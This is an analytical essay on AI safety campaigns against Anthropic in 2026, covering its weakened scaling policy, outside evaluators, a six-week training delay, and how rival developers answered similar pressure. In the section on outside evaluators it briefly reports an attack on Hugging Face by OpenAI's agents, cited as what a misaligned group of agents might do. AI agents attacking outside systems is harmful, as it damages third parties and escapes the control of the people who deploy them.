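Anthropic presented itself as the most responsible developer for five years, and for most of that time it counted safety campaigners among its closest allies. Its branding alone therefore can't explain why some of them turned against it in 2026. The company had also changed by weakening its pledges, coming closer to RSI by its own account and selling shares to the public. Its safety claims may have made those changes more damaging, as the hypocrisy penalty predicts, but the changes could also have provoked protests against a company that made no such claims.

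### What a comparison of five companies can show

Five companies are too few to test whether safety branding makes a developer more exposed. Even if researchers could measure the total pressure on each company perfectly and Anthropic came first, there would be a 20 percent chance of that result if branding had no effect and each company were equally likely to come first. With only one safety-branded company, the comparison would need at least 20 companies to bring that chance down to 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

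Counting campaigns instead of companies seems to provide more evidence, but only if the campaigns are independent. If ten activist groups each chose one of the five companies at random, five or more would choose Anthropic only about 3 percent of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a preference. But if several groups were reacting to the same share offering, the ten campaigns might amount to only four separate decisions. Two or more of four random choices would fall on Anthropic about 18 percent of the time. The campaigns may also not be independent because many of the people involved in November knew each other, and leaders of the PauseAI groups signed the CAIS statement.

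Even if protesters clearly targeted Anthropic more than its rivals, that wouldn't show why. Anthropic differs from the other companies in branding, market value, progress toward recursive self-improvement and ties to the protesters, and five observations are too few to separate the effects of these differences statistically.

The cases are more useful for ruling out extreme versions of each view. Anthropic's former allies organized a public campaign against it, so a safety brand does not make a company immune to pressure, and California's cases against OpenAI and xAI show that a company can attract pressure without one. Statements by Elmore and CAIS are direct evidence that at least some activists chose Anthropic partly because of its claims, although people don't always know or report all their reasons.

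A public share offering by OpenAI could provide a better comparison, because OpenAI would resemble Anthropic in location, technology and burst of publicity but have a weaker safety brand. Protests of about the same size would suggest that the offering mattered more than the branding in November 2026. Callender's next choice of target would also be informative, particularly if OpenAI responded to a hunger strike the same way Anthropic did.

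## How AI developers have answered pressure

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after protesters gathered at its headquarters, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company might have done this even if nobody had protested, although the delay looks like a concession because many of its critics wanted it to slow down.

A change counts as a response to pressure only if it matches at least part of what challengers had already demanded and there is some evidence that the pressure caused it. That evidence could be an admission by the company or the sudden reversal of a plan. Timing alone proves little, because the largest AI developers now face so many demands that almost any change will follow one of them. A fair comparison also has to include the demands that companies refused.

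### Anthropic's weaker safety policy

The 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy moved away from what safety campaigners wanted. In the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised that, whatever other companies did, it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic promises to keep records of all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects and publish risk reports that an outsider has reviewed. The policy also recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even attackers backed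 by the most powerful governments couldn't use the model, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The duty does not apply in a close race against a careless competitor, when stopping would hurt it most. This could easily happen, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

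Anthropic (2026) said in announcing its new policy that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the old policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic said this uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. The new policy also states that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

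Anthropic foresaw part of this problem in 2023 and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it arose. The old commitment may therefore have been sincere, which matters if people dislike hypocrites mainly for deceiving them. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of the commitment still lost that reason to trust it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

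Anthropic softened the revision slightly on April 2, adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the two duties didn't cover. In the record of changes in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company described that day's edits as mostly clarifications. At the end of April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. But in July it weakened a commitment to openness, promising to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

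The April wording matches a small part of what critics wanted, and it came after they complained. But "strongly consider" is much weaker than a promise to stop, and there is little evidence that the critics caused the edit.

### Outside evaluators, but no slowdown alone

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do.

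He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic did not promise to slow down by itself if the second and third steps failed.

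In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the same position in Anthropic's prospectus. He concluded that the company would accept the evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

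Anthropic accepted evaluators, giving up some secrecy and staff time, but refused to slow down unilaterally, which could make it lose its lead. Under Baron and Diermeier's model, any firm would make the same choice. A safety brand could still make a difference by making a campaign more damaging to the firm, but meeting a demand that threatens the whole business may do more damage than any campaign could.

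Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore learn more than before, but they have to trust METR's judgment on much of it.

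It is hard to credit campaigners with this change. The November protesters demanded a halt, which goes much further than bringing in evaluators, and Anthropic had already promised in February to work toward outside reviews. The government may also have had some influence. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the government had pressed the company hard that year. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Trump administration crackdown on Anthropic in June, which began with a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

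Nate Soares, who argues that Anthropic falls short of its own ideals, applies a different standard: whether the company tries to change the conditions that make the race seem necessary. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June the company called for a way for developers to slow down together and check on each other, and Anthropic can point to that call as such an attempt. But if it also lobbied to weaken safety bills, as the Center for AI Safety says, it helped preserve those conditions. By Soares's standard, Anthropic's lobbying may matter more than how many weeks it delays a model.

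### The six-week delay

Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This second group is about 2 percent of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees, though probably a larger share of the people who build models. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model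 to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

These steps fall well short of the ban on recursive self-improvement that the protesters demanded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support only a global, verifiable pause that included China.

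Amodei announced the delay after the protests but may have decided on it before them, since training was due to begin in November. He wrote that no security incident had prompted it and that the company was acting "proactively". Nolan links the waiting period to critics' concerns, but that is a reporter's interpretation.

Twelve days before the announcement, *The New York Times* published the essay reporting that Amodei had urged employees to stop listening to outside activists. In the passage Tadepalli quotes, Amodei also told them the company could pace itself without hurting itself. These remarks suggest that he didn't want to be seen taking orders from activists, but they don't show that activists had no influence. A company that expects more campaigns has a good reason not to admit that one has worked, because that would encourage others.

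Employees may have had more influence than the activists. Some employees had already suggested stopping, and a delay is a natural response to staff who are worried but don't want to quit. Outsiders can't easily separate the two kinds of pressure, because many of the activists were trying to reach those employees.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the delay. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumors were also circulating that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. But it does weaken the argument that a public company can't be cautious without losing investors' support.

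### How its rivals responded

OpenAI made a larger concession in May 2025, when it decided that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the business. It had announced a plan the previous December to end that control. Former employees, nonprofit leaders and Elon Musk had objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had examined the plan. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

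This case meets all three conditions, and the company named the source of the pressure. But the concession was partial. OpenAI still removed the cap on investors' profits, and when it completed the restructuring that October, the nonprofit held only about a quarter of the shares, although it could appoint the company's directors. Unlike the campaigners, the attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. The campaigners probably helped mainly by giving those officials arguments and public support.

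OpenAI has also conceded without a regulator forcing it to. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized within days, and OpenAI soon released former employees from the agreements.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. When critics raised this on LessWrong that summer, an Anthropic co-founder replied that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. In its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising these concerns.

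These two episodes are the fairest comparison between Anthropic and a rival, because the demands were almost the same and both were easy to meet. Both companies conceded quickly. OpenAI's concession probably helped bring about Anthropic's by drawing attention to agreements of this kind.

Google gave way less clearly. In March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests). After reporters asked about it, Google said it would publish one when the model became generally available, but it published a short one in mid-April, about two months before general release. The earlier date suggests that the criticism had some effect, although experts complained that the card contained little about safety.

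PauseAI's protest in London came at the end of June, so it can't have caused the April publication. The group wanted Google to admit that it had broken a promise and to publish such information on time in future. In August, 60 British politicians made a similar complaint in an open letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, so PauseAI did not get the admission it wanted.

xAI has no reputation for safety, but it conceded within weeks when governments became involved. In early January 2026 Musk, who runs the company, dismissed British criticism of the sexual images that people were making with its chatbot, Grok, as an excuse for censorship. On January 9 xAI's social network, X, limited Grok's image tools there to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British media regulator opened an investigation. On January 14, the day California announced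 its own investigation, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reporters still managed to make such images afterward.

Meta also changed its chatbots after public criticism. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them and before the 44 attorneys general wrote their letter. After the letter, at the end of the month, Meta announced further limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers.

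### Did Anthropic give way more readily?

| Company | Demand | Met? | Evidence that pressure caused the change | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End agreements not to criticize it | Mostly | Strong | Critics, OpenAI's example |
| Anthropic | Keep its promise to stop alone | No | None | Campaigners |
| Anthropic | Accept outside scrutiny | Partly | Weak | Government, safety researchers |
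| Anthropic | Stop or slow development | Slightly | Weak | Campaigners, employees |
| Anthropic | Allow any lawful military use | No | None | US government |
| OpenAI | End agreements not to criticize it | Mostly | Strong | Press, former employees |
| OpenAI | Keep nonprofit control | Partly | Strong | State attorneys general |
| Google | Publish a safety report | Partly | Moderate | Press |
| Google | Admit that it broke a promise | No | None | Campaigners, politicians |
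| xAI | Stop sexual images of real people | Partly | Strong | Governments |
| Meta | Protect children from sexual chats | Partly | Strong | Press, attorneys general |

These episodes do not suggest that a safety-branded developer concedes to pressure more readily. Anthropic's rivals made concessions at least as large, and there is usually better evidence that pressure caused them. Anthropic also held out against the Pentagon even after the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Its stated principles made it harder to concede, much as Anheuser-Busch's record on minority hiring made its managers less willing to settle with Jesse Jackson.

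But some demands were harder to meet than others. Musk could restrict one feature of Grok and keep the rest of the business, while the protesters asked Anthropic to give up what its prospectus presents as the center of its plans. A company might be unusually willing to make small changes and still refuse a demand like that. Except for the agreements not to criticize the company, challengers have rarely asked Anthropic and a rival for the same thing.

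The table also omits quiet settlements, and Anthropic may have more of them because many of its staff know the campaigners personally. Anthropic also publishes long explanations of its decisions, so small changes there are easier to notice than at xAI.

Most of the clear concessions by rivals involved regulators or other officials, so they were not purely private politics under Baron's definition. Press reports and complaints from former employees were enough when the demand was easy to meet, as with the agreements not to criticize the company. In these cases, no campaigners without official help clearly won a change that would cost a developer much of its business.

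### Should campaigners press the most sympathetic company first?

Some campaigners think it makes sense to start with Anthropic because its employees share many of their fears. They also hope that other developers will follow its example. Raemon, for instance, argued that OpenAI would be less interested in recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less interested too.

Amodei says that responsible practices can spread between companies through hiring. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is speaking from memory and has a strategy to defend, but his account of how companies compete for scarce researchers is plausible.

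The RSP provides better evidence. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have now done so. Governments also encouraged this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote the first RSP on its own initiative, so its spread shows that other developers may copy Anthropic, but it doesn't show that campaigners can make Anthropic set a good example.

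Companies may copy bad examples as well as good ones, and GovAI is concerned that others will copy Anthropic's weaker RSP. That is a reason to press Anthropic when it weakens its commitments, even for people who consider it the best of the developers.

Others object that pressing the more careful company handicaps it. An invented example shows when this would matter. Suppose a careful developer does 30 percent of the industry's most advanced work and its rivals do the other 70 percent, with twice as much risk for the same amount of work. Total risk is then:

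0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7

If pressure makes the careful developer lose 10 percentage points of the work to its rivals, total risk rises from 1.7 to 1.8. But if the rivals also copy enough of its safeguards to cut their own risk by more than about 6 percent, the total falls below 1.7 and the campaign has done some good. This calculation leaves out any benefit from slowing the whole industry.

The objection also holds only if the careful developer is safer than its rivals; otherwise, losing work to them doesn't increase the risk. The objection applies much more to demands for delay than to demands for outside evaluators, which hardly slow a company down. Nobody yet has good evidence of how much work would move to rivals after a delay of a few weeks.

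Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others when it isn't the leader, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it has less need to race for first. He also thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are badly inadequate, so he sees limited value in other companies copying them while the race speeds up.

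A separate dispute is whether harsher criticism would drive away sympathetic employees. Tadepalli doubts it would, partly because of his experience helping to organize the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California. Most of the students he talked to liked their advisers and worried about harming those relationships. The organizers explained that the strike wasn't personal but didn't tone down their message, and the professors he spoke to understood.

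That is one person's experience, and the strikers had leverage because the university needed their work. Anthropic's employees have that kind of leverage over the company, but the protesters outside its offices don't, which makes it more important for them to keep the employees on their side. No one seems to have compared whether politeness or bluntness would do that better.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any AI company should decide how fast the industry moves. He notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. This offers some support for the hope that other developers will follow Anthropic's example, although praise does not commit them to anything. But Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead of its competitors. On his view, campaigners should spend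 less effort choosing between developers and more on persuading governments to regulate all of them.
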